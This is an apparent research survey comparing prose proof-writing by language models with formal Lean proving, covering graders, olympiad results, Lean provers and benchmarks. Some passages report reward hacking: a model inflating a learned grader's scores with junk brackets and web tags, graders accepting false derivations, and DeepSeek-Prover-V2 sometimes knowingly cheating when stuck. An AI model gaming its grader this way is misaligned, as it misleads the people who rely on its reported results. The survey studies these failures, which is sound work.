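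Repeated grading can make up for a weak grader. If a single report has only a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, 64 independent reports have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9⁶⁴). The second grader then has to confirm a reported fault, which is easier than finding one. This partly answers the doubt, raised against Szegedy's proposal, about whether checking is easier than proving for a language model.

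A grader that can't detect a certain kind of fault will miss it even if it checks the proof 64 times. The automatic labelling procedure then labels the bad proof as perfect and trains the next grader on that label. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. They used no human labels in the last two rounds of training. Step graders trained on labels from Lean or Isabelle might help here, since a proof assistant can flag faults the grader would miss.

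DeepSeek alternated between the two tasks, training the grader first and then training the same model to write proofs. The finished DeepSeekMath-V2 does both.

### Olympiad and Putnam results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports checking each one. It chose the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pairing of a proof with a report. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the final proofs.

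| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad scores were good enough for a gold medal. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the highest human score was 90. All three contests took place before DeepSeek published the model, so its training text may have contained some of the solutions.

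People gave the marks, so they are much better evidence than a learned grader's scores would be. The grader also did well in this test. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. For olympiad problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 is a direct counterexample to the necessity claim, because it learned to write proofs from experts, learned graders and prose, with no formal checking of proofs.

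DeepSeekMath-V2 provides less evidence about the usefulness claim, because DeepSeek did not train a copy with rewards from Lean on the same budget. Shao and colleagues also did not report how a prover would have done without the second grader or the reward for honesty, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### A small model trained on graded proofs

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion weights. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, some of them wrong. It then trained with GRPO on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro had written a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, with credit for partial progress and deductions for common mistakes, and a smaller open model used these schemes to grade the proofs. Qwen3-4B did not use Lean at any stage.

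| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano with about 2 million tokens per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion weights) | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

The first two benchmarks measure proofs and the third measures final answers. On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the training gain came from imitating a much stronger model, and the reward from graded proofs added practically nothing. On ProofBench, that reward added over 11 points. It also raised the final-answer score by 10 points, although every training problem asked for a proof. Training a model to write proofs therefore seems to help it find answers too. *Proof or Bluff?* gives reason to doubt that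 training on final answers improves proofs much.

Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs in these tests and had also written the marking schemes for the training, so the model may have learned to write proofs that Gemini in particular marks highly. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems and found no clear sign of deliberate exploitation, but judged that Gemini had given far too high a mark to one incorrect olympiad solution, a long calculation with an algebra mistake and many gaps. The evaluator also found that before this training, the model often argued in circles or simplified without justification, and linked these faults to its earlier training on final answers.

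### Can a learned grader replace a proof assistant?

A learned grader can read any written mathematics. It needs no translation into Lean, so there is no risk that a translation changes the problem, and it doesn't depend on whether a library has the right definitions. For AlphaProof, people had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean, and a separate system handled geometry, while DeepSeekMath-V2 read the problems as written. This advantage grows as the mathematics gets closer to research. MathArena's Lean benchmark includes only results from recent papers whose proofs people could reasonably write in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues say that models would score close to zero without this selection.

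The main disadvantage is that a model can learn to get high scores from the grader without reasoning correctly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model replaced the answer check as the source of reward on school word problems. The grader's scores rose sharply, while the true accuracy of the model in training peaked early. The model had learned to add unnecessary brackets and web-page tags, which for some reason raised its scores. Penalising drift from the original model largely prevented this. A large grader wouldn't reward anything so crude, but it may well reward better imitations of rigour. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a benchmark on which model graders gave nearly perfect scores to false derivations that used invented algebraic facts to reach the desired conclusion.

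Current graders are also less dependable on proofs than the DeepSeek results might suggest. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct USAMO solutions and asked 20 models to mark the resulting 48 proofs out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other, and none of the models matched that. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, so even their scores are a noisy target for training. The best remedy in the study was to have the model argue for every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which case was fairest.

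Research proofs are even harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests graders on papers whose authors later corrected an error. In one comparison, both graders missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight tries per paper. They also reported several other supposed errors per paper, some of which may be real mistakes the authors never listed.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. Models that read a proof and gave a verdict repeatedly accepted some of the invalid proofs and rejected valid ones for pedantic reasons. They made the same mistakes from run to run, which is a problem for DeepSeek's method of labelling by repetition, because it works only if different reports miss different things. The method of checking seems to matter more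 than the number of checks. A system that went through each proof step by step, and had to confirm a flaw before reporting it, found the fatal error in all ten invalid proofs. It accepted eight of the eleven valid ones and got stuck on the other three over unstated conventions. The result is impressive, but the sample is very small, and nobody has shown that such a checker would stay reliable as the reward in a long training run.

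People still grade the most important results. The acknowledgements of *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training a Nemotron model for olympiad problems, list five people who helped grade proofs.

A learned grader can therefore replace a proof assistant where its mistakes are rare and people can catch them, as with olympiad problems. On research problems, it misses more errors and fewer people can notice them. Shao and colleagues don't present their grader as a rival to Lean, and DeepSeek has also built a Lean prover. They argue that better reasoning in prose has already made formal provers far more efficient, and they expect further progress in prose to help them too.

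## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: prose and Lean on the same problems

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but months after the contest. Four other companies had tried them in July, when the problems were new. OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered language models that wrote proofs in prose, while Harmonic, a start-up, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered systems that wrote proofs in Lean. All four eventually solved problems 1 to 5, and none solved problem 6.

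| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Harmonic (Aristotle) | ByteDance (Seed-Prover) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language of the proofs | prose | prose | Lean, plus a geometry program | Lean, plus a geometry program |
| Problems solved | 5 (35 of 42 points) | 5 (35 of 42 points) | 5 | 4 by the deadline, 5 later |
| Time | two sessions of 4.5 hours | two sessions of 4.5 hours | days | days |
| Translation of the problems | none needed | none needed | by hand | by hand |
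| Check on the proofs | three former medallists | official IMO coordinators | software | software |

Among the prose results, Google's had the most independent marking. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators used the same criteria as for students. OpenAI arranged its own marking, and its three graders had to agree on every score, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

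The IMO confirmed Google's solutions, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, how much computing they used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She adds that models often write many solutions and submit the best, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in one paper.

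### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computation when answering. The model had no tools or internet access. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI also said that it had not trained the model specifically on olympiad problems. About two months before the contest, the IMO had invited the company to enter a Lean version. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean", according to its researcher Noam Brown, whom Willison also quotes.

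Google prepared its model more specifically for the olympiad. Luong and Lockhart say the team trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving. The team also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

Neither company said whether its training data contained Lean. Google's "theorem-proving data" could be prose, Lean or both. These two results are evidence that prose is enough only if Lean played at most a small part in training, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

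### Why Google moved from Lean to prose

Google had come within a point of gold in 2024 with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Luong and Lockhart say the drawbacks of that approach were that it needed experts to translate between prose and formal languages and that it took days. The 2025 model worked "end-to-end in natural language" and finished within the contest's time limit.

Both reasons concern convenience and speed, and neither implies that AlphaProof's training had stopped working. Google continued to develop its formal systems. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful future systems to combine fluent prose with verified reasoning.

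Some people also moved from one approach to the other. Nine of the ten people who wrote the AlphaGeometry 2 paper appear in Google's credits for the 2025 result, and one of them, Thang Luong, led the work. So Google's prose model benefited from a team with long experience of formal systems, even if its training included no Lean.

### Aristotle: planning in prose, proving in Lean

Harmonic's system is a poor example of formal reasoning on its own, because it plans in prose. *Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic team, describes how it turns a prose argument into pieces that a Lean search can handle:

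1. A language model writes a prose proof of the target theorem.
2. It reorganises the proof into a series of lemmas (small intermediate results), each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and the model corrects any errors.
5. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.

Suppose the target is that the sum of two odd squares always leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. A sensible prose proof first shows that every odd square leaves remainder 1. After step 4, Aristotle might have this:

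```lean
lemma odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry

theorem target (m n : ℕ) (hm : m % 2 = 1) (hn : n % 2 = 1) :
    (m ^ 2 + n ^ 2) % 8 = 2 := by sorry
```

Here `%` gives the remainder, and each `sorry` marks a gap for the search to fill. If the model had written 16 instead of 8, the lemma would be false, since 3² = 9. The search can detect this because it may also try to prove the negation of each goal.

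If the theorem remains unproved, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the language model for a revised list. The revision keeps the proved lemmas and adds others to correct a wrong plan or break up steps that were too large. For hard problems, Aristotle also retrains its model on its latest attempts, including those on lemmas from abandoned plans.

The search resembles AlphaProof's, but its model has over 200 billion weights, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion, and can reason in prose before choosing a tactic. The model also writes comments next to its tactics, and these comments remain visible later in the proof, while the earlier reasoning does not.

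Harmonic started from a pretrained language model, then alternated between searching for proofs and training on the nontrivial ones. Most of the problems came from automatic translation. When a problem came with a prose proof, another model judged whether the Lean proof followed it, and Harmonic discarded the Lean proofs that didn't.

Early in training, Harmonic forced the model to write comments. The model kept writing them later, when it was rewarded only for successful proofs, and *Aristotle* takes this as confirmation that prose helps the formal search. That may be right, but the model could also have kept commenting because nothing discouraged it. A run in which the model was never allowed to comment would show which explanation is correct. Any benefit would be transfer from prose to Lean, not the reverse.

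### What Lean changed in the proofs

Problem 4 asks when a certain infinite sequence of positive integers can exist. In one of Aristotle's prose drafts, the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" and must therefore eventually become constant, but a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. The draft used "decreasing" to mean three different things. When Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, it kept the main idea and fixed the error, and the comments in the finished proof explain the argument correctly in prose.

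Formal training is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, but here Aristotle corrected it by writing the proof in Lean, and nothing suggests that its next prose draft was any more careful. The drafts and corrected comments could be good training data for a prose model, much like the step labels in *LeanPRM*. Harmonic did not report trying this.

Working in Lean also led Aristotle to unusual mathematics. Problem 1 is about lines through points in a triangular grid, and most people's solutions use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This fact is obvious from a picture but tedious to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic argument about permutations that leave no element in place. A model trained this way may learn to produce arguments that are easy to formalise, which are not always the clearest to a reader.

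### Seed-Prover

ByteDance's system relies less on a complete prose plan. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a language model that writes whole Lean proofs, beginning with useful lemmas, and revises them when Lean reports errors. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if its proof passed and 0 if it didn't, with a penalty for attempting the theorem before writing any lemmas. The developers left out of training any problems that the model already solved more than a quarter of the time.

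For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures about properties that might be useful, such as that an unknown function is increasing or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or refute each one. After several days it has thousands of proved facts, from which it selects a few hundred to help with the main problem. The lemmas it succeeded in proving only rarely were often the crucial ones.

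The developers also used prose to train Seed-Prover, randomly adding hints and complete proofs in ordinary language to the prompts. For problems that asked for an answer, a general ByteDance model proposed one before experts wrote the statements in Lean.

By the IMO's submission deadline of 18 July, Seed-Prover had proved problems 3, 4 and 5, and its geometry program had solved problem 2 in under two seconds. Seed-Prover finished problem 1 after the deadline. Riehl describes the official performance as silver-medal level.

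*Seed-Prover* argues for Lean because prose gives no clear training signal for proofs, and cites AlphaProof's success on problems that prose models could not solve. This was a fair reading of 2024, but the same paper reports that in 2025 Gemini solved five problems in prose, while Seed-Prover solved four within the time limit. Google's training signal for prose, whatever its source, was evidently good enough for olympiad problems.

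### How much the tie can show

The choice of problems probably explains much of why the results look so even. According to *Seed-Prover*, olympiad enthusiasts rated problems 3, 4 and 5 at 25, 15 and 15 on their hardness scale, and Seed-Prover had already proved older problems rated 35 and 40. Problem 6 was widely considered the hardest of the year. Five problems were within reach of a strong system and one was not, so systems with quite different abilities could get the same score.

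Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also thought the contest taught us little, because earlier models already had much of the ability that Gemini showed. But public models were still well behind, and the best scored slightly under 40% in the tests that *MathArena* (2025) describes. Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one problem when the best of four attempts counted, while Riehl says no public model produced a completely correct solution.

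The four systems also differed in many ways besides the language of their proofs. Harmonic disclosed only a lower bound on its model's size, and OpenAI and Google disclosed no sizes. Nobody published comparable figures for computing power. The Lean systems took days and the prose models took hours, but prose models can run many attempts at once, so they may not have used less computation. The Lean systems also received problems that experts had already made precise, with a proposed answer filled in.

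Aristotle and Seed-Prover began as general language models. Their developers could therefore have compared the models' prose proofs before and after Lean training, but they reported only formal results.

The contest matters more for the claim that models need formal proofs to learn to reason. Two models wrote rigorous prose solutions to new problems, and official judges graded one model's solutions. The developers haven't disclosed the training data, so both models may have learned from formal proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 makes that explanation much less likely, because DeepSeek described how it trained the model.

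### Buzzard's worries about both approaches

Kevin Buzzard doubted that success at the olympiad would soon carry over to research. Riehl quotes him recalling that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". In October 2025, he worried that prose models made too many mistakes for mathematicians to rely on them in research, and that many research problems could not be stated in Lean because its library lacked the definitions.

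The comparison with a new undergraduate soon became inaccurate. Language models had already been trained on much of the background to research problems, which an eighteen-year-old would need years to learn, and by the following summer they were solving open problems.

His worry about prose was better founded. Riehl had found that chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked wrongly assumed that a fact about ordinary categories also holds for infinite-dimensional ones. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues still gave unreliability as the reason to have models write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI had turned down the Lean contest, but it published Lean versions of proofs when it released a large set of research results in October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). By then the company evidently saw some value in Lean,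 at least for checking finished work.

The missing definitions were an obstacle in 2025, but machines can now supply many of them. People translated all the olympiad problems for the Lean systems that year. By May 2026, Axiom Math's prover could take a research problem in prose and write the Lean statement itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In October, Axiom Math (2026) announced that the same prover had formalised new results related to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. While formalising a published proof in group theory, the company's engineers also found counterexamples to one of the claims the proof used.

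### The 2026 Olympiad

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports Xiaohongshu's claim that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's score in a statement that appears in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题* (2026).

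*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three. Huawei instead used an agent built for competitions. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (钟, 2026), the agent turns the problem into a "formal representation" and can call programs for algebra and geometric drawing. This representation might be Lean, but it could equally be a set of equations. We therefore can't learn much about formal training from either company's result.

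Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems in a separate test, and much cheaper models did respectably. Cline, which makes a coding tool, reports a score of 16 for the open model Qwen 3.6 35B, equal to the median human contestant's, for about 23 cents. According to the headline of its post, a DeepSeek model achieved a gold-level result for 12 cents.

Prose models succeeded again in 2026, but it is unclear whether Lean systems matched them again, because the news coverage mentions no entry with proofs in Lean. Another olympiad would be unlikely to show which approach is better, now that the best systems get full marks.

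## Lean provers built on models that reason in prose

In early 2025, language models were much better at mathematics in prose than in Lean. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeepSeek models on miniF2F. The Lean prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 50.0% of the problems in up to 32 attempts each, while DeepSeek-R1 solved all of them in prose. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of prose, since a prose solution to a competition problem is usually marked correct if its final answer is correct. But the gap was large, and it suggested that developers could build better provers by starting from a model that already reasons well in prose and teaching it to write its reasoning in Lean.

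### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek did this in April 2025. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, which could plan proofs but was poor at writing complete ones in Lean. They made their training examples as follows.

1. DeepSeek-V3 works out in prose how to prove a theorem, then writes an outline in Lean with gaps.
2. A small Lean prover with 7 billion weights tries to fill each gap.
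3. If it fills them all, the pieces together form a complete Lean proof.
4. The researchers attach this proof to DeepSeek-V3's prose reasoning, and the two become one training example.

Suppose the theorem is that the product of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6. In prose, one of any two neighbours is even and one of any three in a row is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3, and therefore by 6. The outline might look like this:

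```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h6 : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  exact h6
```

Each `have` states an intermediate result, and the small prover works on each one separately. When it gets to `h6`, it can assume `h2` and `h3`.

Ren and colleagues kept only theorems that the small prover had failed to prove whole but could prove in pieces, which left hundreds of examples. They fine-tuned a model with 671 billion weights on these and on Lean proofs without prose. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to proofs that passed Lean's check and 0 to the rest. The proofs often departed from the model's plans, so early in training they also penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas. This made the proofs more accurate, especially for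 complex theorems.

The finished model can write Lean directly or reason in prose first. A 7-billion-parameter version learned partly from the large model's proofs.

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Lean only | Prose first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 671 billion | miniF2F | 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 671 billion | miniF2F | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| 671 billion | PutnamBench | 1,024 | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |
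| 7 billion | miniF2F | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| 7 billion | PutnamBench | 1,024 | 23 of 658 | 11 of 658 |

On miniF2F, an attempt with prose was about nine times as long as one without, but the extra computation doesn't explain the large model's gain. The model did better in 32 attempts with prose than in 8,192 without it, even though the 8,192 used about 29 times as many tokens in total. Some of the gain may come from training, because the final stage of reinforcement learning was for the prose mode.

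The small model did worse on PutnamBench with prose than without it. Ren and colleagues noticed that its Lean-only proofs often used the same two library facts about the sizes of sets, so one trick may account for much of the difference. The large model also tended to add short comments to its code in Lean-only mode, much as Aristotle did.

Ren and colleagues also compared Lean with prose on 15 AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 in prose, by majority vote over 16 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 6 in Lean, with the answers supplied and up to 512 attempts. They concluded that the gap between formal and informal reasoning was narrowing quickly. That seems fair for competition problems, although finding an answer and proving a given one are different tasks.

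Kimina-Prover, released at about the same time, was trained to combine prose and Lean in the opposite order. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers started with Lean proofs and their prose counterparts, then had general models write reasoning that could have led to them. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning that followed, which used a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for inconsistency. The 72-billion-parameter version proved 52.9% of the problems in miniF2F with one attempt per problem.

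### FATE: good prose, almost no valid Lean

Competition problems need little background, so they hardly test a model's knowledge of Mathlib. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two sets of 100 algebra problems each. FATE-H is at the level of honours or graduate courses, and FATE-X is at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. For 38% of the FATE-X problems, the researchers supplied definitions that Mathlib lacked.

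All the models whose reasoning was visible worked out a prose proof before writing any Lean, without being told to, so experts could mark the prose and the Lean separately. In the table, the prose scores are for one attempt and the Lean scores are for the best of 64 attempts.

| Model | FATE-H, prose | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, prose | FATE-X, Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
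| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

For comparison, PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of FATE-H and 21% of FATE-X in prose. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore about as good as these specialists, but it produced no valid Lean proofs. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X.

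Having to write Lean also seems to have made DeepSeek-R1's prose proofs worse. Its score on FATE-X rose from 33% to 43% when the researchers gave it the problems only in words and asked only for prose proofs.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at what went wrong in Lean when the prose proof was right. They counted these faults on FATE-H:

| Fault in the Lean code | DeepSeek-R1 (71 proofs) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (39 proofs) |
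| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib facts that don't exist, or misuse of real ones | 70 | 35 |
| Mistakes in Lean's syntax, types or style of proof | 70 | 36 |
| Changes to the opening lines of the file | 63 | not counted |
| Other faults, such as gaps or endless repetition | 18 | 19 |
| Lean code that doesn't follow the prose proof | 0 | 3 |

The models usually tried to write down the right argument, but they didn't know Lean and its library well enough. A search tool and Lean's error messages can help with this, but the models had neither in this test.

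A good prose proof can also be an awkward plan for Lean. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a competition problem that asks for a proof that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are non-negative whole numbers whose sum is 12. The prose proof rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13 and uses the fact that the product is largest when the three factors are equal, which gives 5³ − 13 = 112. The Lean proof uses the fact that each number is at most 12 and has the computer check every case. Both proofs are valid, but a model that learned only the second would learn little about inequalities.

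Writing Lean did occasionally improve the mathematics. In one FATE-X problem about a group of 1,785 elements, DeepSeek-R1 tried to count all the elements by their order but forgot those whose order is not prime. It noticed the omission while writing the count in Lean. Jiang and colleagues found only a few such cases, and in all of them the model returned to prose to correct the mistake.

### Did Lean training improve the prose?

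DeepSeek developed both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In mathematics, it used reinforcement learning to reward R1 for correct final answers and Prover-V2 for valid Lean proofs. Their prose scores on FATE are therefore the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of the two kinds of training, and R1 did far better. Prover-V2's prose was only about as accurate as that of DeepSeek-V3, the general model from the same base.

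Jiang and colleagues attribute this to what they call *effective reflection*, the ability to find a flaw in an argument, work out its cause and fix it. DeepSeek-R1 could sometimes reflect in this way, but when DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got stuck, it tended to start again or announce a new approach without changing the logic. It also sometimes attributed the failure to the problem statement or knowingly cheated.

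This is evidence against transfer from Lean to prose, but the comparison has several weaknesses. DeepSeek did not give the two models equal amounts of training. The experts marked prose that the prover had written as preparation for Lean, and it might have written better prose if asked for prose alone. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also learned to plan by imitating DeepSeek-V3, which lacked effective reflection, so the poor result may be due to DeepSeek-V3 rather than Lean. Researchers could test this by training DeepSeek-R1 further in Lean and having experts mark its prose before and after.

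### Seed-Prover 1.5

By late 2025, models that reason in prose seemed to be doing better than formal provers. DeepSeekMath-V2's near-perfect Putnam score was far above AlphaProof's 56% on PutnamBench. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) compares these results and asks whether formal proving with language models is still worth pursuing.

They say it is, mainly because Lean is a good place for a model to practise. The model can try a lemma, read the error, look up a theorem and try again, and Lean's final verdict is reliable. Their prover works as an *agent*, choosing when to run Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program. It proves one lemma at a time and keeps the finished ones, so it never has to rewrite the whole proof. The reward is 1 for a complete proof and −1 for a failure.

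During training, the agent's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. Later versions proved more theorems with fewer searches of Mathlib, which suggests that the agent had memorized parts of the library. Lack of this knowledge had held the models back on FATE.

Like Aristotle, the full system starts with a prose proof divided into lemmas. One model writes the proof and another turns it into a Lean outline. If the agent can neither prove nor refute a lemma, the system repeats the procedure on that lemma.

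Lean alone can't provide the reward for training the outline model, because it would accept an outline whose only lemma restates the theorem. ByteDance therefore added a learned grader. An outline earned a reward only if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and the grader gave it a quality score of at least 0.7. The prose model also checked every lemma, and any false lemma disqualified the outline. The researchers found that refuting lemmas took fewer resources in prose than in Lean.

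| System | PutnamBench (660 problems) | FATE-H | FATE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean agent alone | 359 | 57% | 10% |
| Full system, with prose proofs and outlines | 580 | 80% | 33% |

The full system also had a larger computing budget, so the prose stage may not account for all of the improvement. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours.

These results answer ByteDance's question for Lean proving, but again nobody tested whether practice in Lean had improved the model's reasoning in prose. The researchers also doubted that the system could contribute much to research, because research depends on results from many papers, which somebody would first have to find and formalise.

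### Reasoning or recall?

A model might do well in Lean by remembering how people use familiar theorems. Li (2026) tried to rule this out in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* by modifying the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players build up arithmetic in Lean from a few axioms. The modified version, the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, replaces the names of definitions, operations and theorems with random characters. For example, the theorem `add_zero`, which states that a + 0 = a, might become `xq7`, which states that `a ⊛ pz = a`. The model receives all the definitions and earlier theorems in this form and may use only basic tactics.

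Li tested five models on 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, with five runs at each level. All the models became slower. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems, but DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not. Li concludes that the first two rely partly on familiar names, while the other three can reason from structure alone.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data allow. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and GPT-5's result was fairly close to the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). The scrambled game is still ordinary arithmetic, so a model could recognise it by its structure, although Li saw no model do so openly. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 provide the most useful comparison for the question of training. Both held up, so a model doesn't seem to need intensive Lean training to cope with unfamiliar symbols.

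### Formal languages closer to prose

If the notation is what holds models back, another remedy is to change it. Mizar, Naproche and Isabelle's proof language Isar already read more like ordinary mathematics than most Lean code does. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a language that lets the writer leave some things ambiguous at first.

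To write "Let xₙ = aⁿ⁺¹ (0 < a < 1); when n → +∞, we have xₙ → 0" in Lean, the writer has to establish that such an a exists, define x as a function and express the limit with the right library definition. The relaxed language keeps the sentence almost as it is, and a later stage determines what each expression means. For example, |x| can be the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and the system infers which from how the proof uses x. If the usage doesn't settle it, a language model chooses from a fixed list. The system then lists every claim that still needs a proof, and a language model writes short scripts to prove them.

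Hui and colleagues tested the translation on 3,600 problems from an analysis textbook. A model with 235 billion weights, given 16 examples in the prompt and allowed to reason first, succeeded on the first try 70.3% of the time. A much smaller, older model reached 83.6% on held-out problems after fine-tuning on 2,000 successful translations. The language therefore seems easy to learn, but a translation counted as a success if it led to well-defined claims, whether or not anyone could prove them. Leaving the ambiguity until later also doesn't ensure faithfulness, because the system can still choose the wrong meaning.

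Models have since become so fluent in Lean that they may no longer need an easier language, though one might still help people who want to read and check what a model writes.

### General models in late 2026

General models began to overtake specialised Lean provers in late 2025. On *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory, an agent using GPT-5.2 with at most four rounds of revision beat specialised provers that had 32 attempts. It solved 2.5% of the hardest problems, and only when it received prose along with the formal statement.

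Scores on FATE-X, where every model had scored zero, rose quickly. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports 24% for a simple agent, and in October *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher scores. The h1 program lets a general model edit a Lean file and search Mathlib, and shows it the errors and remaining goals after each edit. When a proof fails the final check, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The program doesn't tell the model how to plan or divide up the proof.

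| System | Kind of model | FATE-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best result in the original FATE study | all kinds | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained for Lean | 33% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | trained for Lean | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | general | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 | general | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | general | 90% |

h1 did just as well on competition problems with other general models. With GPT-5.5, it proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad in Lean, a formal counterpart to that year's perfect scores in prose, although it was not a contest entry.

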